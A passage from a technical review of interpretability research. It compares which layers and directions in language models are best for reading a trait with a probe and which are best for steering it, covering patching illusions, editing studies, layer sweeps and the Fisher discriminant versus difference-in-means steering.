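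Dose curves, which show the effect at several strengths, guard against comparing one layer at its best strength with another at a poor one. McKenzie and colleagues found that the right strength differed between features. Llama restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies when each feature had its own strength, but in at most 2.7% when all features shared one. The shared strength was too weak for some features and produced gibberish with others. Each point on the curve also needs a coherence score, so that incoherent text doesn't count as a change of character.

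Scaling the steering vector by the typical activation length at each layer helps when comparing layers, but any other scaling matters too. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which studies emotion in a speech model, describes its scaling as giving α the same meaning at every depth. But its published code also multiplies the vector by 1 − layer/31. With the default α of 0.30, the vector's length is 22% of the typical activation length at layer 8 and only 7% at layer 24, so a comparison across depths using this code would favour the earlier layers.

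### The subspace-patching illusion

A patch can produce exactly the right answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three internal values:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The third value carries x to the output. The first also contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it were not always 0.

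Running the network on x = 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and running it on x = 5 gives h = (5, 0, 5). Patching the third value from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run changes h to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5, as expected. A researcher could instead patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two values, neither of which affects the output in normal use. The runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). This changes h to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5, because the patch moves part of the difference in the first value into the second, which is normally 0.

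Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In their sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone whom the model has to name. The correct answer is "Mary". They searched for directions that carry the order of the names and patched them to make the model prefer "John". In the table, 0% means that the patch had no effect on the model's preference and 100% means that it removed the preference for "Mary" on average.

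| What they patched | Effect |
|---|---|
| All neurons in the layer 8 feed-forward block | −8% |
| One direction among those neurons | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the block's output weights ignore | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same stream direction, without the ignored part | 127.5% |

Replacing the whole block had no useful effect. Replacing one direction within it had a substantial effect, but most of that effect disappeared without the ignored part. The residual stream direction passed the same test. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem, which is reassuring for most persona and refusal studies.

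Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next weights ignore, so a sound explanation can involve such directions too. They apply the test to the toy network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part that the next weights ignore turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

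This counterexample depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line along which it points, which means rescaling it to length 1. The patch then gives h = (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the test does not reject the third value. It doesn't reject the misleading direction either, because that direction has the same remainder once rescaled. The toy network is too simple to show whether the test works.

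The other objections are stronger. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's actual answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that moves the preference halfway is still important. Another objection is that, in their second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may encode little more than "give the other answer". Both sides accept that the patch in the toy network works, but they disagree about what to call it. Either way, researchers trying to locate a trait should compare a direction's effect with the effect of replacing the whole component.

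### Successful edits and the location of a fact

Research on facts had already raised doubts about the link between location and control. Causal tracing adds noise to a subject such as "Paris" so that the model can no longer complete a statement about it, then restores the original activations at a few layers to see where this recovers the answer. Researchers developing editing methods had used tracing to decide which feed-forward weights to change.

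Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with editing success for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. Editing did not work best at the layer where tracing located a fact, although it should if tracing finds where the fact is. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

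Editing scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the last layer's poor result probably accounts for much of the 94.7%, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Layer choice then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. Makelov and colleagues show that an edit to a layer's weights can work through a normally inactive pathway, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

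Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, extended the question to truthfulness. They repeated the method of Li and colleagues on Alpaca 7B, steering the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes. They also steered 16 randomly chosen heads, a control the original study lacked. With ordinary difference-in-means vectors, the probe-selected heads did much better than the random ones.

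Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Editing the selected heads worked about as well as training the output weights of all the attention heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. The success of the edit is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. Of the 24 single heads they tried, five worked as well as the full training, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

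A trained edit adds its own information, so it mainly tests whether a location can influence the output. A difference in means is less flexible, so its success at some heads but not others is somewhat more informative. But Wang and Veitch point out that a head with a poor probe also yields a noisy difference in means. The random heads may have done badly at first because the vectors were bad, not because the heads were in the wrong place. A layer may score poorly in a steering sweep for the same reason.

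## Studies that compare the best layer for reading with the best layer for steering

Because probing takes little compute, researchers often probe every layer and then steer at the layer where the probe does best. This makes sense only if the layers that are easiest to read are also the most effective to steer. Several studies from 2026 tested this by measuring both in the same model. They often found that the best layer for reading was far from the best layer for steering, but neither was consistently earlier in the model. Some of this distance arises because probes can perform so similarly across layers that which layer scores highest means little.

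### Three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B

Bajwa and Poesio compared deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B. The deception examples, described earlier, differ only in the system prompt. The high-stakes examples contrast user messages, such as a request for ideas for a park and a request for help with a dam that may fail. In the sycophancy examples, a professor states a belief and the assistant either agrees with a false claim or tells the truth. In 29% of the non-sycophantic replies, the assistant agrees with a true claim, so a probe that detected only agreement would make many mistakes.

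To choose a layer for reading, they computed the difference in means on four fifths of the training data and measured its AUROC on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set once. They chose the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC. To choose layers for steering, they added each layer's difference in means at that layer alone, then chose the five adjacent layers whose separate effects had the largest sum.

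| Behaviour | Best layer for reading | AUROC there | Best block for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 (depth 0.38) | 1.000 | 11–15 (0.34–0.47) |
| High stakes | 20 (0.63) | 0.949 | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) |
| Sycophancy | 19 (0.59) | 0.940 | 6–10 (0.19–0.31) |

For high stakes and sycophancy, reading works best nine or ten layers after the steering block ends. For deception, the best layers for reading and steering seem to coincide, but the reading curve is nearly flat. The probe's AUROC is at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13. A slightly different set of examples could have put the peak at layer 20, five layers past the steering block. A probe can therefore read deception almost perfectly over about a third of the network, and layer 12 is not meaningfully better than the other layers in that range.

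The sycophancy peak might have fallen at another layer if the probes had used only the last token. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer using activations averaged over the whole reply, although the two kinds of reply differ mainly in their last word. On held-out examples at layer 19, a difference in means computed from last-token activations scored 0.976, compared with 0.928 for the averaged version.

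Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. Their deception examples differ only in the assigned persona, while recognising sycophancy requires the model to combine the reply with the truth of the claim, and recognising high stakes can depend on a whole situation. This is plausible, but three behaviours are too few to establish it. The depth also varies between studies. Earlier researchers used the same high-stakes training data on a 70-billion-parameter model and chose layer 31 of 80, a relative depth of 0.39, compared with 0.63 for Bajwa and Poesio. However, the earlier researchers ranked layers by the accuracy of a logistic regression probe.

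### The normalised indirect effect

The steering blocks in this study come from a measure called the normalised indirect effect (NIE), which Bajwa and Poesio adapted from Marks and Tegmark. The model reads two worked examples, then a transcript, then a question about whether the behaviour is present in the transcript. It writes no reply. The researchers record the difference between two probabilities at the point where the answer would begin:

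PD = P(yes) − P(no).

They average PD over transcripts without the behaviour, over transcripts with it, and over the first group again while steering. Then

NIE = (PD steered − PD absent) / (PD present − PD absent).

An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means it moved the model's judgement as far as the real behaviour would have. For example, if PD is −0.6 without the behaviour, 0.2 with it and −0.2 under steering, the NIE is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

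The NIE can become very large when its denominator, the natural gap in PD between the two kinds of message, is small. On held-out high-stakes messages, steering with the difference in means gave NIEs from −4.30 to 1.57, a range of 5.87. PD can only run from −1 to 1, so the natural gap was at most 2/5.87, or 0.34. Steering therefore appears strong partly because the unsteered model distinguishes the messages rather weakly.

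Claude Haiku 4.5 rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly each of the steered model's own replies showed the behaviour. The table compares these ratings with the NIE for the difference in means at coefficients of 1 and 2.

| Test set | NIE at 1 and 2 | Rating without steering | Rating at 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, only the system prompt differs | 0.00, 0.05 | 2.12 | 2.00, 2.92 |
| Deception, the answers differ | 0.13, 0.35 | 6.71 | 7.12, 6.71 |
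| High stakes, real conversations | 0.72, 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.92, 2.38 |
| High stakes, similar to training | 1.54, 1.57 | 4.08 | 5.88, 7.54 |
| Sycophancy, similar to training | −0.53, 0.68 | 1.08 | 9.71, 1.00 |

In the first three rows, the replies barely changed, even where the model's judgement of a transcript changed a lot. In the fourth row, both measures rose. In the last row, the two measures moved in opposite directions at a coefficient of 1. The replies' rating rose to 9.71, but coherence fell from 8.58 to 2.88, so the higher rating may reflect damaged text more than sycophancy. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and the researchers did not compare the judge's ratings with human ratings.

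The sycophancy result also shows a problem with choosing the block from the effects of steering single layers. Layers 6 to 10 had the largest total effect when steered one at a time with a coefficient of 1, but steering them together with the same coefficient moved the judgement away from sycophancy. Steering adds a vector at each layer whose length equals the gap between the group averages, so steering five layers is a much stronger intervention than steering one, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects.

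The NIE probably favours early layers too. The researchers steered only the transcript's tokens, but the model answers at the end of the prompt, so attention has to carry the changed information there. After that, changing the transcript's activations can no longer affect the answer, much as late changes to a shape's token had no effect in Huang and Chang's counting network. When the model wrote its own replies, the researchers steered every token it generated, so later layers could still have affected the replies. But they did not repeat the layer sweep with ratings of replies. Layers 6 to 10 may therefore be the best place to change how Llama judges a transcript but not how it behaves.

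### Emotion in three multimodal models

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared reading and steering in three models that accept text, audio and images. They collected 25 examples of each of five emotions in each medium. To score reading at each layer, they trained one linear probe on the audio examples and another on the images, tested both on the texts and averaged the two accuracies. They then steered one layer at a time towards joy, anger or sadness while the model generated text, adding a vector whose length was always the same fraction of the activation's length. The steering score was the rise in the probability that a separate classifier gave to the target emotion.

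| Model | Layers | Reading peak | Steering peak | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 28 | 27 (depth 1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best layer for steering stays in a narrow band, from 0.48 to 0.74 of the network's depth, while the best layer for reading varies across most of the network. These depths treat the last layer as 1.00, so they are slightly higher than the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Steering peaks at an earlier layer than reading in Qwen and Phi-4, but at a later layer in MiniCPM.

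Three facts make the scatter in the reading peaks less striking. In Qwen, steering peaked at layer 20, where the probes had already reached 95% of their maximum accuracy, so accuracy was nearly flat across most of the seven-layer gap between the steering and reading peaks. The probes also measured how well emotion transfers from sounds and pictures to text, which may peak at a different layer from the accuracy of an ordinary probe trained on text. Finally, the test set had only 125 texts, so a typical transfer accuracy of about 56% has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points.

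The correlations also suggest that reading and steering are related, since in each model the layers that were easier to read tended to be easier to steer. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count the reading and steering curves as separate if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second condition.

The evidence for the steering band is weakest in MiniCPM. When the researchers steered that model towards joy at four layers together, the joy score rose by only 0.022, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.064 to 0.122. The same method raised it by 0.549 in Qwen and 0.415 in Phi-4. If steering hardly works in MiniCPM, its peak at layer 19 may be noise. The band would then rest mainly on Qwen and Phi-4, whose peaks define its two ends.

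### The 26-fold difference

Wang and colleagues also report that steering Qwen in the effective middle-to-late layers is about 26 times as strong as steering it where the probes do best. The table gives the results for this comparison, each from 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Rise in joy | 95% interval | Rise with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
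| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

The 26-fold ratio of 0.549 to 0.021 compares steering four layers with steering one. Comparing single layers gives a ratio of 0.152 to 0.021, or about 7. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from steering four layers instead of layer 18 alone. The intervals for the two single-layer results overlap, and both include zero.

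Even the factor of 7 is unreliable, because its denominator is close to zero. Subtracting the effect of the random directions leaves 0.219 for layer 18 and 0.002 for layer 27, which would raise the ratio to more than 100. The plain difference of 0.13 in the joy score is a better summary.

The full sweep gives stronger evidence that position matters. The researchers steered at each of Qwen's 28 layers and generated 100 texts per emotion and steering strength. Steering at layer 18 raised joy by 0.194, while steering at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27 had almost no effect. They also steered 12 pairs of layers, including pairs near the end of the network. The strongest pairs were drawn from layers 14, 18 and 22, so middle-to-late layers did best even when the number of steered layers was equal.

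Most of this evidence is about joy. In the single-layer sweep, the largest rise for anger was 0.079, at layer 17, and the largest for sadness was 0.040, at layer 20. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate the four-layer steering on 150 prompts, the rise was 0.246 for joy and about 0.02 for anger and sadness.

### A formula for the best steering layer

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to explain why steering stops working near the end of Qwen. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation to show which next tokens it would favour. The word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary up to layer 22, then jumped to the top at layer 23. The researchers suggest that steering works best shortly before this jump, when the model already represents the emotion but its choice of words is not yet fixed.

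They turned this idea into a formula:

steering effect at layer L ∝ (probe accuracy at L − θ) × (number of layers after L − τ).

Either factor is set to 0 if it would be negative. The emotion must therefore be readable with accuracy above θ, and enough layers (more than τ) must remain for the change to have an effect. Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model. The formula then correctly put the steering peak at layer 20 in Qwen, but put it at layer 16 in Phi-4, one layer too late. In MiniCPM it gave layer 10, while the measured peak was layer 19.

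The two successes are weak evidence, since the researchers adjusted two numbers, θ and τ, to match one. The failure is more informative, because no choice of θ and τ could have avoided it. After the reading peak, probe accuracy is lower and fewer layers remain, so both factors in the formula shrink and it can never predict that steering peaks after reading. Suppose θ is 0.2 and τ is 0, and MiniCPM's probe accuracy is 0.50 at layer 10 and 0.45 at layer 19. Layer 10 has 25 layers remaining and layer 19 has 16, so the formula gives 0.30 × 25 = 7.5 for layer 10 and 0.25 × 16 = 4 for layer 19.

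Wang and colleagues propose that each model also has an earliest depth at which steering can take effect. MiniCPM is a poor test of that idea because it barely responded to steering. A better test would be a model that responds strongly to steering and whose best layer for steering still comes after its best layer for reading.

### Two traits with opposite orders

Llama 3.1 8B is such a model, at least for sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker measured reading and steering at ten depths in three models, for truthfulness and sentiment. They steered one layer at a time along the difference in means. In Llama, the vector they added was always 10% as long as the activation. For truthfulness, the score is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer to a question relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the model read the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the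 score is the change in the log-odds of a positive next word over a negative one. The table shows half of the layers tested in Llama.

| Layer | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
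| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness and sentiment are both easiest to read at layer 14, but steering works best at layer 10 for truthfulness and layer 28 for sentiment. The truthfulness peak is fairly sharp, since the steering effect falls by more than 90% between layers 10 and 24. For sentiment, the effect stays between 0.97 and 1.14 from layer 16 to layer 28, which is closer to a plateau than a peak.

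Steering also peaked later for sentiment than for truthfulness in the other two models. In Qwen, which has 32 layers, it peaked at layer 28 for sentiment and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Gemma, which has 48, it peaked at layer 24 for sentiment and layer 21 for truthfulness. The reading curves were again much flatter than the steering curves. From 37.5% of the model's depth onwards, reading AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any trait in any model.

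### Speech recognition

In speech models, a probe's accuracy sometimes predicts where steering helps. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, studied three speech-recognition models, each with 24 layers. Probes could read a speaker's recorded sex, age group and accent from the activations. The researchers steered a model's activations for a group of speakers it transcribed poorly towards its activations for a group it transcribed better, to try to reduce the number of wrong words.

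They then compared two rankings of the layers, one by probe accuracy and one by the largest benefit from steering at any strength. For age in HuBERT, the rankings had a correlation of 0.643, and the best layer was 13 for reading and 12 for steering. For sex in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the best layer was 9 for reading and 23 for steering.

The comparison changes the trait as well as the model, so it can't show which of them matters. The benefits were also small. Bourrel and colleagues retested 22 promising settings, and none reduced the share of wrong words by as much as 0.7 percentage points. In Whisper, the clearest reductions for sex were about 0.2 points, so the ranking of its layers may be mostly noise. The HuBERT correlation is harder to dismiss, but neighbouring layers resemble each other, so it is less certain than a test that treats them as independent would suggest.

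The study also shows that changing a later probe's result does not guarantee a change in the output. In Wav2Vec2, the third model, steering male speakers' activations at layer 4 raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8.1% to 99.9%. By the last layer, the share was 40.6%, almost the same as without steering, and the transcripts were slightly worse.

### Diffusion language models

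A diffusion language model starts with masked or scrambled text and refines all positions over many steps, instead of generating one token after another. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compares two small diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD. Both have 12 layers and 124 million parameters and were trained on the same data, but with different objectives. The researchers steered SAE features for sentiment in three adjacent layers at a time. They then measured how much the share of positive texts differed between strong steering in one direction and strong steering in the other.

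| Model | Best layer for reading sentiment | Effect at layers 5–7 | Effect at layers 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 8 (84.7% accuracy) | 74.2 points | 62.1 points |
| SEDD | 11 (83.2%) | 38.8 points | 90.8 points |

In MDLM, steering worked best at layers 5 to 7, before the reading peak, and its effect fell to 59.8 points at layers 9 to 11. Layers 5 to 7 were the earliest block tested, so steering could peak even earlier. The reading peak was again slight, with accuracy between 82.7% and 84.7% from layer 5 to the last layer. In SEDD, the later layers were better for both reading and steering.

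Zhou and colleagues explain the MDLM result by distance, since an early change passes through more layers and can grow along the way. But SEDD has just as many layers and shows the opposite pattern, so distance can't be the whole explanation. They therefore attribute the gap to the training objective. That is a reasonable guess from one small model per objective, but results from LLaDA, a larger model with the same type of objective as MDLM, count against it. LLaDA's probe accuracy was 98.1% at layer 23 and 98.0% at layer 26, where steering worked best. Zhou and colleagues describe a mild gap in LLaDA because its strongest individual features were at layer 14, but by probe accuracy there is hardly any gap.

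### Why the steering peak moves

The table compares the main results, with the steering score and the size of the push for each.

| Study, trait and model | Reading peak | Steering peak | What the steering score measures | Layers steered together | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio, deception, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.34–0.47 | Judgement of a transcript | One, then summed over five | Gap between group averages |
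| Bajwa and Poesio, high stakes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.19–0.31 | Judgement of a transcript | One, then summed over five | Gap between group averages |
| Sadeghi and Becker, truthfulness, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.31 | Preference for the true answer | One | 10% of activation length |
| Sadeghi and Becker, sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.88 | Next word | One | 10% of activation length |
| Wang and colleagues, emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.00 | 0.74 | Emotion in the written text | One | 12% of activation length |
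| Zhou and colleagues, sentiment, MDLM | 0.67 | 0.42–0.58 | Sentiment of the written text | Three | Several strengths |
| Zhou and colleagues, sentiment, SEDD | 0.92 | 0.67–0.83 | Sentiment of the written text | Three | Several strengths |
| Bourrel and colleagues, sex, Whisper | 0.38 | 0.96 | Wrong words | One | Best of several strengths |
| Bourrel and colleagues, age, HuBERT | 0.54 | 0.50 | Wrong words | One | Best of several strengths |

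The best layer for steering seems to depend most on how steering is scored. In Llama 3.1 8B, it ranges from a relative depth of about 0.2 to 0.9. It is latest when the score is the probability of the next word, because steering in the last layers can directly make positive words more likely. A general direction for truth can't directly make the right answer more likely, because the right answer differs from question to question. Later layers have to combine the direction with the content of the question, which would explain why steering for truthfulness has to start earlier.

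*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* supports this explanation. It measured next-word probabilities for simple facts, such as sums and capital cities, in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering had no effect in the early layers and worked best in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens predicted the best steering layer much better than the probe did. For four of the five kinds of fact, steering at the layer where the logit lens most often gave the correct answer worked as well or almost as well as steering at the best layer. The exception was geography, where the logit lens was most accurate at layer 25, but steering worked best at layer 22 and had almost no effect at layer 25. The logit lens may also be a better guide for facts than for personas, because it relies on the next word, while a persona shows over a whole reply.

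The best steering layer depends partly on the trait. Using the same score and method for both traits, Bajwa and Poesio found that the best block for steering was later for deception than for high stakes. In Qwen2.5-Omni, joy, anger and sadness peaked within three layers of each other, but these traits are closely related. Sadeghi and Becker changed the score along with the trait, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

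Steering one layer at a time can also miss an effect that requires steering several layers together. Bigelow and colleagues chose layer 9 of Llama 3.1 8B because probes there were close to their best for every story property they tested. But the effect of steering along their probe direction lasted to the output only when they steered a range of layers.

The size of the push is the hardest thing to match. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, describes it by the ratio

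η = |α| m / r,

where m is the average length of the steering vectors at a layer, r is the typical length of the stream there and α is the steering coefficient. If m is 2 and r is 10 at an early layer, a coefficient of 1 gives η = 0.2. If m is 6 and r is 60 at a later layer, the same coefficient gives only 0.1, although the added vector is three times as long. Bajwa and Poesio's push, the gap between group averages, has the same ambiguity. Fixing η removes this problem but not every difference, since layers may respond differently to equal relative pushes. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the overall steering peak moved from layer 18 to layer 20 when Wang and colleagues raised the push from 8% to 12% of the activation's length.

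Raj reports η for each result but still compares layers by α. For seven behaviours in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure picks the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, then limits the strength to protect scores on tests of general knowledge, science and common sense. It would miss a layer that might have a weaker effect at the same strength but do less damage, and so allow stronger steering. Lu and colleagues could have found such a layer, because they weighed safety against capability at each depth when they chose where to cap the Assistant Axis.

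## Why the best direction for reading differs from the best for steering

The best directions for reading and steering can differ within a single layer as well as between layers. Many directions at one layer carry information about a trait, and the one that predicts the trait best usually isn't the one that changes behaviour most. Sadeghi and Becker designed their study mainly to test this, and their layer sweep was a check on it.

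### How a probe tilts away from the mean difference

The difference in means, written Δμ here, ignores how much activations vary within each group. A good classifier has to allow for that variation, because a direction separates two groups poorly if activations also spread widely along it for unrelated reasons. The within-class covariance matrix, Σ, records the spread. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each number within a group, and its other entries measure how far pairs of numbers rise and fall together. If both groups follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance, the best possible classifier is linear, with weights

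w = Σ⁻¹Δμ.

Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. Under the same assumptions, logistic regression approaches it as the data grow.

Suppose a layer's activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂. Honest replies average (1, 0) and dishonest ones (−1, 0), so the difference in means is Δμ = (2, 0), and h₂ alone carries no information about honesty. Both numbers rise with the formality of the text, so they vary together within each group, with a variance of 1 each and a covariance of 0.9. The Fisher discriminant points along (1, −0.9).

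A probe along Δμ uses only h₁, which mixes honesty with formality, and is right 84% of the time. The discriminant computes h₁ − 0.9h₂, which subtracts most of the formality, and is right 99% of the time. For example, a formal but dishonest reply might have h = (0.6, 1.5). The probe along Δμ gives it a positive score and labels it honest, while the discriminant gives it 0.6 − 1.35 = −0.75 and labels it dishonest.

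Now suppose that in later layers, raising h₁ makes the reply more honest and changing h₂ has no effect. A push of length 1 along Δμ raises h₁ by 1. A push of the same length along the discriminant adds (0.74, −0.67), so it has 26% less effect on honesty, because the weight on h₂ that made the probe accurate doesn't help with steering.

Sadeghi and Becker studied a family of directions between these two ends:

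w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Adding λI adds λ to every variance. As λ grows, the covariance matters less and the direction gets closer to Δμ. In the example, w(λ) points along (1, −0.9/(1 + λ)).

| λ | Direction | Probe accuracy | Rise in h₁ from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 99% | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 94% | 0.91 |
| 10 | (1, −0.08) | 86% | 1.00 |
| Infinite (Δμ) | (1, 0) | 84% | 1.00 |

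### What the algebra leaves open

The last column depends on later layers responding only to h₁. If they calculated h₁ − 0.9h₂, as the probe does, a push of length 1 along the discriminant would change the result by about 1.35, compared with 1 along Δμ. The algebra explains why a probe tilts away from Δμ, but not how later layers respond.

This may be why theoretical arguments about steering reach different answers. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers the case where every pair of replies differs by the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector exactly, while a classifier may only approximate its direction. EleutherAI, a research group, argues that edits along Δμ are optimal in the worst case. *WAQS* (2026) models the two groups as Gaussian and derives the Fisher discriminant as the steering vector when their covariances are equal.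 Under that model, Δμ is right only if Σ is the identity matrix. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) also steers along the discriminant. The two directions coincide when activations spread equally in every direction, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, but real activations are far from equally spread.

Sadeghi and Becker's argument for Δμ comes from neuroimaging, where researchers distinguish between the filter that best extracts a signal and the pattern that signal produces in the data. Multiplying the filter by the covariance gives the pattern. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0), which points along Δμ. So if steering should imitate the change that normally accompanies the trait, Δμ is the natural choice. Only experiments can show whether the model responds best to that change.

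### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B at a relative depth of about 0.44. They used 5,882 true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They computed Δμ and Σ on half of each dataset. They then tested 14 directions, Δμ and one for each of 13 values of λ, for both reading and steering on the other half.

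A push of fixed length may disturb the model more in one direction than in another, so they compared the directions at an equal side effect. They measured the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p).

Here p₀ and p are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if steering changes nothing and grows as the probabilities move apart. They steered at six strengths and interpolated to find each direction's effect at a fixed, small K. A direction therefore can't rank higher just because it changes the probabilities more on neutral text, though it might still change them more on the test questions.

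The table gives λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension (1 in the example above). A range covers values of λ whose results were within one standard error of the best. The last column compares steering at λ = τ with steering along Δμ.

| Trait and model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Steering effect at λ = τ, relative to Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 |
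| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 |

In every row, the best direction for steering is closer to Δμ than the best direction for reading is. For reading, Δμ had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes. Gemma is the most extreme case. Its Δμ for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.596, barely better than guessing, but steering along it shifted the model's preference towards true answers by more than half a nat, multiplying the odds by about 1.75.

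A simple model predicts where the steering curves peak. It assumes that behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along Δμ:

relative effect = relative strength × cosine similarity with Δμ.

For example, if a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with Δμ, and its side effect is mild enough to allow a push 1.4 times as strong, its relative effect should be 0.42. The predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00, but their sizes matched less well. At λ = τ, the predicted relative effect for truthfulness was 0.38 in Llama (0.21 measured) and 0.33 in Gemma (0.64 measured).

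### How stable the best steering direction is

For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than Δμ on new reviews. Much of this gain arose because the researchers had computed the directions from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts included only the first 24. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen.

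Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma. The direction at λ = τ now steered 1.3 times as strongly as Δμ, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of Δμ by two thirds. Even in this case, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was. The exact optimum also changed when the researchers rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it. The evidence therefore supports steering along a direction closer to Δμ than the best probe is, but gives less support for steering along Δμ itself.

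The gap was smaller when Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards a third behaviour, saying "I don't know" to factual questions, which is closer to refusal. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, steering along Δμ raised the share of such replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while steering along the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points. Δμ had a clear advantage only in Llama.

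Model size may matter too. Marks and Tegmark argued in 2023 that logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to avoid interference from other features. Their 13-billion-parameter model responded far more to the difference in means than to the logistic regression direction, but in the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions from the same statements about cities had nearly equal effects. The difference in means scored 0.58 for making false statements seem true and 0.89 for the reverse, while logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99.

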